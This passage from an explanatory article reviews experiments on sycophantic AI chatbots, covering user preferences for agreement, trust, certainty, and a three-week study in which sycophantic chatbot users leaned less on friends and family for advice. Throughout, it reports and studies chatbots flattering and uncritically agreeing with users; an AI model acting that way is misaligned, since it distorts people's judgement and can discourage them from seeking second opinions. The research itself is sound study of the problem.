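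That model was extremely agreeable, as Carro acknowledges, and people who ask when something happened want the correct date. Self-reported trust in the model fell significantly only among participants who learned the correct answers afterwards, so its mistakes may have put people off more than its agreeableness did. Carro also excluded 70 people because they hadn't followed the instructions or because the agreeable model had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. The experiment is useful mainly as a sign that people won't accept agreement beyond some level.

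Conlon and Schwardmann found a much milder dislike of extra sycophancy. On five-point scales, people rated the extra-sycophantic chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this difference was only marginally significant. These differences are tiny, but they don't support the idea that users want more and more agreement.

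The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the experiments compared different amounts of sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues and Ibrahim and colleagues compared an agreeable chatbot with one that withheld approval or criticised the user, and people preferred the agreeable one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared an already agreeable chatbot with an even more agreeable one, and people slightly preferred the less agreeable of the two. Users may like more agreement only up to roughly the level that current models show.

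The kind of sycophancy matters too. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Sun and Wang found that a model gained trust by agreeing with people without flattering them. In the donation experiment, Maier and colleagues found that the more an adviser seemed to agree with people, the less manipulative they considered it, whether it was human or AI. This is a correlation, but it gives some reason to doubt that users will grow suspicious of a sycophantic adviser.

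Preferences could still cause harm if people sought advice mainly on the decisions where it distorts their judgement most. Conlon and Schwardmann tested this by asking participants whether they would rather chat about the current task or a later one. People were more likely to want to chat about complex tasks and tasks with a right answer, and less likely to want to chat about moral tasks. They showed no tendency to choose the tasks in which the chatbot made participants' choices diverge. Outside an experiment, though, someone who wants advice about a quarrel with her sister isn't choosing between that and help with a tax calculation.

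### Three weeks of agreeable advice

Most of these experiments involve a single session. Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people in the United States for three weeks to see whether the effects accumulate. They randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations about personal matters. The researchers chose topics in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, because unthinking approval could do harm.

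People who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood, found the conversations more helpful and expressed stronger intentions to act on the advice than people who used the neutral or challenging chatbot. They were also more certain of their views than people who used the challenging chatbot, but not detectably more than people who used the neutral one. This again suggests that some of the apparent effect of sycophancy on conviction is due to the choice of comparison. The sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect on intellectual humility.

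The clearest changes were in where people would turn for advice. Participants in every group still preferred close friends and family to the chatbot, but the preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among those who used the sycophantic chatbot than among those who used the neutral one. The sycophantic chatbot's users were also slightly less satisfied with their other social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. Both differences are about 0.2 standard deviations. The satisfaction measure was planned only as exploratory, so that result needs to be replicated.

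A shorter experiment in the same research suggests how this could affect decisions. After one conversation about a personal problem, 592 people rated what it would be like to discuss it with someone close to them. Those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make themselves understood, and felt more strongly that they had already discussed the problem enough.

If Anna feels that way after her chat about pensions, she may not mention the 4% to a colleague who would have told her about the employer's match. She would then miss a second opinion because of the sycophantic advice, even if the chat had moved her in the right direction. Ibrahim and colleagues did not record whether people skipped conversations like the one with the colleague, but they found that participants with the sycophantic chatbot spent as much time with other people as those with the neutral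 one. Those participants could therefore still have talked to a colleague or friend who might disagree.
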